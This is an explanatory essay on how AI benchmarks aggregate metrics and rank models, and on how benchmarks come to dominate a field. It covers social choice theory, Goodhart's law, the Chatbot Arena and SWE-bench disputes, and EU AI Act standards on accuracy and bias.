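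Arrow's non-dictatorship condition matters more when the voters are people than when they are metrics. A hospital could sensibly rank apps by recall and use cost only to break ties. Recall would then be a "dictator" in Arrow's sense, but nobody would lose a vote, because metrics have no interests. If the voters are patients and doctors, letting one of them decide the whole ranking is much harder to justify.

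We also can't tell from the theorem how often a rule will fail, and rules differ a lot. In *VOTE'N'RANK* (2022), Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues tested several voting rules on 30 entries to GLUE, a benchmark of language tasks. They added the entries one at a time in random order and counted how often a new entry changed the order of those already ranked. On average this happened about eight times under the Borda count, but only about three times under the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an entry beats by majority and subtracts the number it loses to. It never happened when they averaged the scores, because a new entry doesn't affect the other entries' averages. The human baseline also ranked up to 13 places higher under some voting rules than under averaging.

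On some other benchmarks, the choice of rule hardly matters. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well language models use software tools for financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the mean of nine metrics. When its developers used the median instead, the rank correlation with the original was 0.974, so only one of the 78 pairs of models swapped places. Rankings on *PhysicsBench* (2026), which covers models for engineering design and simulation, are less stable. Its own method orders roughly one pair in seven differently from a rescaled average, and one in eight differently from the Borda count. Checks like these require no new tests, and readers can use them to judge whether the choice of rule is worth debating.

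### Why diverse benchmarks are less stable

Zhang and Hardt suspected that a benchmark's overall ranking depends more on irrelevant changes when its tasks produce different rankings of the models. To test this, they needed to measure how much the task rankings differ and how unstable the overall ranking is.

They call the disagreement "diversity" and calculate it as

W = 1 − 12S / [n²(m³ − m)],

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. To get S, they add up each model's ranks across all tasks, take the difference between that total and the average total, square it, and sum the squares over all the models. W is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. If the three metrics in the formal logic example were tasks, W would be exactly 1, because each model comes first once, second once and third once.

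They call the instability "sensitivity". For benchmarks that average scores, they replace some of each task's labels with random ones and look for the mixture that changes the ranking most. Sensitivity is the share of model pairs whose order reverses. If a share α of a task's labels stays intact, a model's expected score on it becomes

α × (original score) + (1 − α) × (score on random labels).

The last part is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. Adding noise to a task therefore has the same effect as giving it less weight in the average, and sensitivity shows how much power whoever sets the weights has over the ranking.

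| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open models, mixed mathematics, science and common-sense questions, while most tasks in GLUE resemble each other. Across the score-based benchmarks, task diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and at 0.77 with the largest move. Both figures appear to include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which probably strengthen the correlations.

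The percentages in the table are worst cases, in which some tasks can lose 99% or more of their weight. Under a more realistic limit, where no task on OpenLLM could lose more than half its weight, 13% of pairs of models still reversed order and one model moved by 45% of the length of the ranking.

For benchmarks that rank by win rate, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added whichever weaker models changed the order of those top models most. The correlations with diversity were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the top-fifth list or more. But seven of these benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and such a move could be as few as two places.

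Designers have to trade a stable ranking against diverse tasks, however carefully they choose the tasks. A benchmark whose tasks all rank systems the same way is stable, but one of those tasks would be enough. If the tasks measure different things, the ranking depends on the designer's weights, including the equal weights that many designers use by default.

### Using metrics that line up

One way round Arrow's theorem is to give up unrestricted domain. A rule doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings if some never occur.

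The best-known restriction is single-peakedness. Suppose the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each metric, one model scores highest and scores fall with distance from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparison then never produces a cycle, provided the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd. If the top model on each metric is listed in order along the line, counting repeats, the winner is the one in the middle of the list.

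Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the MMLU questions on human aging. A late version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest output. The models fit on a line with the earlier GPT-4 between the other two. The earlier GPT-4 wins because it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

Single-peakedness held on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that the researchers tried, or 41%. It held most reliably when the metrics were similar. Most of HELM's accuracy metrics are near-duplicates that differ mainly in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate in an answer. The condition held in 411 of the 415 combinations that used only metrics of this sort, but in only 1,015 of the 3,071 that included at least one measure of time or length.

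Majority comparison also gives each metric one vote, so whoever draws up the list of metrics controls the result. If three of five metrics are near-duplicate measures of accuracy and the other two are time and length, the most accurate model will nearly always rank first. Designers can give a metric extra weight this way deliberately or by accident.

Gordienko and colleagues think it is reasonable to drop unrestricted domain because metrics behave in systematic ways. Larger models, for example, tend to be more accurate and slower. But Arrow included the condition because people choose a voting rule before they know how anyone will vote, and benchmark designers are in a similar position. They can check that today's models follow a pattern, but a new model may not follow it.

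### Adding up scores

Designers can also give up Arrow's restriction to rankings and use the scores themselves. The best-known argument for adding them up comes from an economist, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. His theorem is about people rather than metrics, and it has two main assumptions:

- Each person, and an impartial observer who judges on behalf of society, values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
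- If everyone affected is indifferent between two gambles, the observer is too.

The observer's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities U, plus a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The second assumption means that W can depend only on the individual utilities. For each person, the value of an even gamble between two outcomes, X and Y, is halfway between the values of X and Y. By the first assumption, the observer's value must be halfway too. The same holds at any other odds, and only a weighted sum of the individual utilities (plus a constant) has this property for every gamble.

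The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose between two skin-cancer systems. System A makes ten misses and five false alarms, and system B makes one miss and 400 false alarms. If Ana thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and Ben thinks it is as bad as 20, Ana will prefer B and Ben will prefer A.

| | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, counting in false alarms | 1,005 | 500 |
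| Ben, counting in false alarms | 205 | 420 |
| Total in false alarms | 1,210 | 920 |
| Ana, counting in misses | 10.05 | 5 |
| Ben, counting in misses | 10.25 | 21 |
| Total in misses | 20.3 | 26 |

Ana prefers B and Ben prefers A, whether their losses are measured in false alarms or in misses. But B has the lower total loss in false alarms, and A has the lower total in misses. To choose a unit, somebody must decide whether it is a false alarm or a miss that is equally bad for Ana and Ben. That means comparing one person's losses with another's, which Arrow thought made no sense. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of people's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless the measurements are comparable between people.

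Harsanyi held that the weights could have an objective basis or depend on value judgments, depending on how much people know about the individuals involved. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Sen was not persuaded the theorem mattered much for ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the now standard objection that the utility numbers may have no connection with well-being. The numbers come from choices between gambles, so they may partly reflect how cautious a person is.

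Averaging benchmark scores involves a similar choice of units. The HELM project originally ranked models by win rate, but its newer leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), use the mean score. A model's mean score doesn't depend on which other models are ranked, but Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, found win rates harder to manipulate.

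Tests with a wider spread of scores then count for more in the average. On HELM's leaderboard for long documents, also from Stanford CRFM, scores range from 0.35 to 0.70 on one question-answering test but only from 0.110 to 0.176 on summarising. Llama 4 Scout is the best of the 11 models at summarising but comes eighth overall, because even its lead over the worst model on that test adds little to its average. If every test is rescaled to run from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash drops from third to fifth, though by tiny margins, and GPT-4.1 stays first. Rescaling also brings back the earlier problem, because adding one very bad model changes the scale for all the others.

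### Setting a minimum for each metric

An average lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. Designers who find this unacceptable can require a minimum on each metric instead. System B meets a minimum recall of 95% and A does not, whatever other apps are on sale. If the clinic also required a precision of 50%, A would meet that minimum but B would not, so neither app would qualify, even though one would still have the higher average.

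Minimums work because they grade the models instead of ranking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if voters use grades such as "good" and "poor", ranking candidates by their median grade can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions once those conditions are reworded for grades. Ranking them by their lowest grade does too. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem doesn't cover grading.

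However, the grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If voters can have very different ideas of "good", grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies again. With metrics, somebody has to decide what level of recall is as acceptable as, say, a two-second wait. Minimums also do little to distinguish between models that all pass or all fail. For models that fail, Rofin and colleagues include a score that ranks them by how far they fall short of the minimum.

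### Publishing no overall ranking

Finally, a benchmark can publish the separate scores and let readers combine them. HELM started in 2022 with seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023, *HELM Lite*). Readers can at least rule out any model that does worse than another on all seven. If there are too many metrics to read, designers can publish a selection. *Metritocracy* (2025) studies how to choose the selection so that it reflects when a model ranks near the top on a large enough group of metrics.

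Many leaderboards still give each model a single overall score. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, describes its HUMAINE leaderboard as multi-dimensional rather than a single ranking, but its main table gives each model one score. That score is the model's expected total points from one match against each of the other 26 models, so it depends on which models take part.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases where majority comparison gives no consistent ranking. If one model still beats every other, the benchmark's organizers can name it the winner. Otherwise, they can publish a shortlist, the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group. The researchers tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, using accuracy, training time and prediction time. Majority comparison gave a consistent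 ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one of the seven models. Users can choose from the shortlist according to their own priorities.

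## When a few benchmarks set the metric for a whole field

Few people compare a shortlist of models for themselves. Researchers, investors and buyers mostly rely on a handful of well-known benchmarks, and so accept the metrics their makers chose. This is centralised metric-setting, in which one or a few bodies set the metric that many others must use. Often no rule requires developers to use it, but if they report results on an unfamiliar test, readers have nothing to compare those results with.

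Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links two turning points in AI funding to benchmark results. In 1987, a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the leading AI methods for transcribing speech did no better than simple statistics, which helped bring on a long slump. Interest revived in 2012, when a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying pictures from the ImageNet collection. These results gave funders a reason to act, though two tests alone can't explain 25 years of funding.

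Benchmark scores also affect which papers are published and which models companies buy. A typical deep learning paper presents a new method, runs it on a few familiar datasets and offers the higher score as the reason to publish. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) traces coding scores from launch announcements to sales presentations and company purchases. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

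### What a shared test achieves

Researchers call the usual arrangement the common task method. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes it in three steps:

1. Split a dataset into training data and test data.
2. Let competitors do whatever they like with the training data.
3. Rank their models by their scores on the test data.

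When a field shares a benchmark, every model faces the same cases and the same metric, so nobody can win by choosing easier questions. Scores are easy to verify, because checking one means running a program again rather than asking experts to judge a theory. Newcomers also benefit, because a student with an unfashionable idea and no reputation can prove the idea's worth with a high score. Other sciences rely more on peer review and citation. According to *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, agreement reached this way emerges gradually and reflects several values at once. That process is slower, and it probably gives established researchers more influence.

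In statistical theory, researchers should keep test data secret, because anyone who sees it can tune a model to it. Machine-learning researchers instead put theirs online for everyone to use, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked despite this.

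A few benchmarks can serve a whole field partly because a test may still rank models correctly when its scores are too high. Suppose two models would answer 70% and 75% of new questions correctly, and familiarity with the test adds eight points to each. Their scores of 78% and 83% are inflated, but the better model still scores higher. If familiarity instead adds ten points to the weaker model and three to the stronger one, the weaker model scores higher, 80% to 78%. So a public test can still rank models correctly despite a good deal of overfitting, provided that they all overfit to about the same extent.

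### Fewer datasets from fewer places

Researchers often have good reason to keep using an old benchmark after somebody builds a better one, because the results they want to beat were measured only on the old one. Each new paper that uses the old benchmark strengthens that reason by adding another result to compare against.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was in machine learning research. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use ten datasets equally often and 0.9 if they use only one of the ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of unused datasets grows. They found that research communities were concentrating on fewer datasets over time, and that a few elite institutions had created many of the datasets in use. Koch discusses the study in an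 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022).

That research predates today's chatbots. In a more recent case, developers measured progress in AI coding mainly on SWE-bench Verified for about a year and a half. Its 500 problems all come from 12 open-source Python projects. A company whose engineers use another programming language had to guess how far the scores applied to it.

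Relying on a few benchmarks can also narrow what researchers work on. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews and computational analyses to argue that benchmarking led AI research to focus on ever-larger deep learning models. They credit this focus with great achievements, but also blame it for slow progress on explaining models' decisions, preventing ethical harms and saving energy. This is plausible, since a method that uses half the electricity ranks no higher on a leaderboard that records only accuracy. It is harder to know what researchers would have achieved without the benchmarks. Deep learning may have crowded out other approaches partly because it worked better.

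### Goodhart's law

A benchmark that brings money and prestige also attracts people who want a high score by any means. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. Several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that moved steadily with it, but in most cases the relationship then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the popular version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

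Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that the law matters especially for AI because training a model consists of optimising a measure. They cite a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant of four ways in which a metric can fail as a target:

- Regressional: the metric differs from the goal, so picking the highest score also picks whatever inflated it, including luck.
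- Extremal: the metric follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes.
- Causal: the metric and the goal usually occur together, but raising one does nothing for the other.
- Adversarial: people deliberately game the metric.

In the 2000s, some English hospitals gamed the government's targets for waiting times in emergency departments. They cancelled planned operations to move staff to emergency care, kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, or put trolleys in corridors and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Software can be gamed too. At least 22 American states used automatic essay graders that gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words.

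Thomas and Uminsky picked cases in which metrics went wrong, so the cases don't show how often this happens. They recommend keeping metrics but using several at once, combining them with qualitative accounts of people's experience, and involving the people a system affects most. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, used to base bonuses on billable hours alone but replaced that measure with seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

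Several metrics are harder to game than one, as long as nobody combines them into a single score. Qualitative accounts, such as one from a patient in an ambulance outside a hospital, can reveal problems that designers had no metric for because nobody foresaw them. But these accounts take time to collect and are hard to compare, so they are unlikely to replace leaderboards in sales presentations.

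### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, looked harder to game than a fixed test because its users write new questions every day. A user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The organisation that runs it, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

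probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

On Chatbot Arena, a model with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of votes. By 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million votes and 243 models and concluded that a few large companies had advantages in testing and in data. Companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

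Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the models are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. The researchers, many of whom work for the AI company Cohere, showed this by entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this difference is within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

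LMArena's better argument is that new votes correct scores inflated by luck. It estimates that 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena also points out that the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed.

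New votes don't remove the advantage of private testing if the versions really differ, because the company can release the one that Arena users like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because the Arena helps developers find their best model. It is a benefit if Arena users want what other users want, but otherwise the company has chosen a model that suits the leaderboard.

The second advantage was data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Past prompts are useful because users repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

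The researchers tested how much such data helps by training three copies of a small model, each on a different mixture of training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

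The paper's headline gain of 112% is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved on Arena-like prompts but not on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is not the Arena, since a language model judges the answers instead of people. ArenaHard's rankings closely match the Arena's, so the experiment is still decent evidence that Arena data can help, but a company's Arena score is unlikely to double.

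The two sides also disagree about whether the rules favoured large companies. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as its system can handle, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some companies knew they could test several versions. Even if the same rules apply to every developer, they favour some over others if few know about them or can afford to build 27 versions.

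Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so it would gain from stricter limits on its larger rivals, but many of the recommendations don't depend on its motives. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, limit private versions to a number such as three, and remove models under the same rules for everyone. LMArena promised to state its testing rules and mark retired models. If a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will also label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. LMArena's changes would make selection easier to see, but they would not require developers to publish the scores of the versions they discarded.

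### An error that everyone shared

Even if every developer has the same access, a benchmark can mislead them all if its tests are faulty. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and must write a patch, or change to the code. The model passes if its patch passes the project's tests, which it can't see. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

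Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and the reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned. In another, the tests checked for three bugs when the report described only one.

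OpenAI audited only problems that the model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier error estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The best model had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests may explain much of the remaining 19.1%.

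Models had also seen some of the answers during training, since the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

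OpenAI's audit concerned correct patches that the tests rejected. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the tests also often accept patches that a project's maintainers would reject. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the bug, while others were just badly written.

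The AI models had no chance to revise their work, which human programmers usually have, and the newest model was from 2025. So the result measures how much the score exaggerated a patch's usefulness, not what current models can do. If Goodhart's law were at work, the gap should also widen as developers optimise for the benchmark. METR found that it grew by 9.6 percentage points a year, but this trend was statistically weak. Among only the models that were the best of their time, it grew by 4.1 points a year, which was not statistically significant.

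OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark made by Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to the same test, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited that benchmark as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

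Others had noticed problems earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. In the discussion at *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider who had checked the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The outsider had reported the problem to the benchmark's makers but got no reply. Outsiders could find the faults because the tasks were public, but it took a large company to change what the field used.

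### Developers who set their own tests

OpenAI also competed on SWE-bench Verified. It built the benchmark, used it to advertise its models and then declared it obsolete. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mentions a possible strategic motive, since leaked answers can make rivals' models look better than they are. The examples OpenAI published are strong evidence of real faults in the benchmark, whatever its motives. But Ganhotra complains that neither audit included a verdict on each task, so others can't recalculate the scores without the faulty tasks.

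The benchmark also mattered for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used software tasks to judge whether a model could act autonomously, which affected the model's risk rating. Tests that reject correct patches make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. A developer that grades its own models may want a high score for marketing and a low one for its risk assessment.

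Companies increasingly use tests that nobody else can check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for the previous model. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no results for competitors' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also advertised scores on their own tests.

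A company's own test isn't necessarily biased in its favour. Cognition, which sells coding agents, made the benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The benchmark's scores depend on criteria written by open-source maintainers, which should narrow the gap that METR found. When Cognition compared six models on this version and the previous one, its own SWE-2 fell from third place to last. But a company can favour itself in subtler ways, for example by choosing to test the kinds of work its customers buy.

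Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer pays the evaluator and can replace it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares this situation with car safety, where buyers don't rely on the manufacturer's own crash tests. It proposes a clearinghouse under US federal oversight that would:

- accredit auditors who meet minimum standards;
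- collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and use them to fund audits;
- assign an auditor to each audit, so that the company can't choose its own.

Assigning auditors neutrally is the most valuable part, because an auditor would no longer lose business by giving a customer bad news. The voluntary fees are a weakness, since the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. Governments may remove that option, as California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

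### Matching the remedy to the cause

Centralisation is not to blame for all these problems, and adding more benchmarks would not help much with most of them.

| Problem | Main cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Research narrows to whatever raises the score | Centralisation | Fund and publish work that does well on other measures |
| Companies release only their best private result | Secrecy and unequal resources | Publish every score and limit the number of tries |
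| Tests reject correct answers or accept bad ones | Poor tests | Audit the tests and publish the verdicts |
| Models have seen the answers | Public test data | Use new or hidden cases |
| Developers choose their own examiners | Conflict of interest | Have someone else pay and assign them |

When a popular benchmark rejects correct patches, everyone who relies on it is misled in the same way, whereas the errors of ten unrelated benchmarks might partly cancel out. But people also check popular benchmarks more thoroughly. OpenAI, METR and Epoch AI all examined SWE-bench Verified, and few organisations would hire six engineers per problem to review a test that hardly anyone used. If each company used a private benchmark instead, metric-setting would be less centralised, but the scores would be harder to trust.

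The remedies for secrecy and for leaked answers also conflict. Publishing the test cases lets outsiders find mistakes but lets future models learn the answers, while hiding the cases makes both harder. Constantly adding new cases is only a partial solution. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by Hardt's research group that progress can stall after a few rounds if benchmark makers keep collecting cases that current models get wrong.

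Ganhotra's proposal avoids some of this conflict. Every score would come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the benchmark, what unstated requirements its tests contain and what its makers did to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a separate score for that part. The same rule would apply to companies' internal tests. A benchmark maker could publish most of this without revealing the hidden cases, but outsiders would have to trust the maker's account unless an independent auditor had access to the cases.

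A clearinghouse could supply such auditors, but it would do little about the narrowing of research and might make it worse. Auditors who need accreditation would have good reason to use the tests the clearinghouse prefers, and developers would then train their models to pass those tests.

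## Metrics set by law and by standards committees

Unlike the makers of a benchmark, lawmakers can make its use compulsory. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to show that any high-risk system they sell is accurate enough. High-risk systems include programs used to sort job applications, score borrowers or help decide who gets welfare benefits. People assessed with these systems usually can't choose a different one, which is a good reason for an elected parliament to decide how accurate the systems must be. In practice, the Act leaves most of that decision to the companies.

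### From an adjective to a number

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a program that picks out promising CVs must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and stay at that level throughout its life. The article doesn't define "appropriate". It requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, and the company selling the program to state its metrics and accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires the company to test the program against metrics and thresholds that are defined in advance and suit the program's purpose.

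The company must also write the technical documentation described in Annex IV. This documentation must include the metrics, the reasons they are appropriate, a description of the test data, and the system's expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used.

The company might write that its program must find at least 80% of the qualified applicants. The company chose this figure, which is the first number to appear in the process.

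| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Accuracy must be "appropriate" |
| Harmonised standard | Standards bodies, with the Commission's approval | How to measure and document accuracy |
| Technical documentation | The company | The metric, the test data and the pass mark |
| Conformity assessment | Usually the company | Whether the system meets the requirements |
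| Market surveillance | National authorities | Whether to accept the company's reasons, if they check |

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which the Commission calls the "presumption of conformity". Companies may ignore the standard, but they then have to prove compliance another way, so most will probably follow it.

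Lawmakers reasonably did not write a numerical pass mark into the Act, since one that suits a cancer test could be too strict or too lax for a CV filter. But the need for different pass marks does not show that the seller is the best person to set them.

### The draft standard on accuracy

prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard, is meant to support Article 15. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), describes the standard's scope as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements for AI systems of every kind, along with a method for adapting them to particular applications. A standard this broad is unlikely to state what share of qualified applicants a CV filter must find. It will more probably set out how the company should work that out and what it should record.

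The draft is late. In December 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published for the committee writing the standards, gave 11 February 2026 as the expected start of the public enquiry. But the Serbian catalogue lists 5 May 2026 for stage 30.99, the international code for the end of the committee's own work on a draft, before the enquiry. On 21 October, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reported only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. All the others, including the one on accuracy, were still in development.

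The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), dated 8 July 2026, gives the delayed standards as one reason for changing the Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

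The Commission cited the quality management standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, nearly nine months after the standard's public enquiry closed on 22 January. At the same pace, the enquiry on the accuracy standard would have to close by about mid-March 2027 for companies to have the standard when the hiring and credit rules take effect. They would then have no time to adapt their systems to it.

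Committees are drafting two more specialised standards that may help companies choose a metric, one on evaluating language systems and the other on evaluating computer vision. Both include guidance on selecting, applying and interpreting evaluation methods. Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT can't expect the same help soon. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026, and pointed developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the presumption of conformity.

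### What a standard can settle

The related draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, gives a better idea of how much a standard is likely to leave to companies. It went out for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, the draft acknowledges that different bias metrics conflict. It requires a company to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. The company records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

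Napolitano imagines 100 applicants in blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 in red shoes, 20 of them qualified. One CV filter recommends 30 people from each group. Another finds 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, 40 in blue shoes and 16 in red. The first filter treats the groups equally in one sense, but it must miss at least 20 qualified people in blue shoes and recommend at least ten unqualified people in red shoes. The second doesn't have to make these errors, but its recommendations reproduce the full gap in qualifications between the groups, even if past discrimination caused that gap. Under the draft as Napolitano describes it, a company could apparently defend either filter.

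The draft does prevent a company from testing its system on ten metrics and then reporting the one on which it looks best, because the company has to choose its metric and tolerances in advance. Testers must also assume that the system is not acceptable until the evidence shows otherwise. These rules are worth having even though they leave the values to the company.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. An accuracy standard can meet these requirements for test procedures, for example by making companies test on people who were not in the training data and report a confidence interval. To meet them for pass marks, the committee writing the standard would also have to decide how bad it is to miss a good applicant compared with wasting an interview, and make a similar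 judgment for every other use the standard covers. Otherwise, it leaves those judgments to companies.

### Who gets to see the choice

Few outsiders will examine the metric and pass mark a company chooses. Napolitano points out that most systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare need no external audit before sale, because the company assesses for itself whether it has met the requirements. Authorities can ask for the bias profile, but people whose CVs the system rejects have no right to know in advance which fairness objective the company chose or how much error it accepts.

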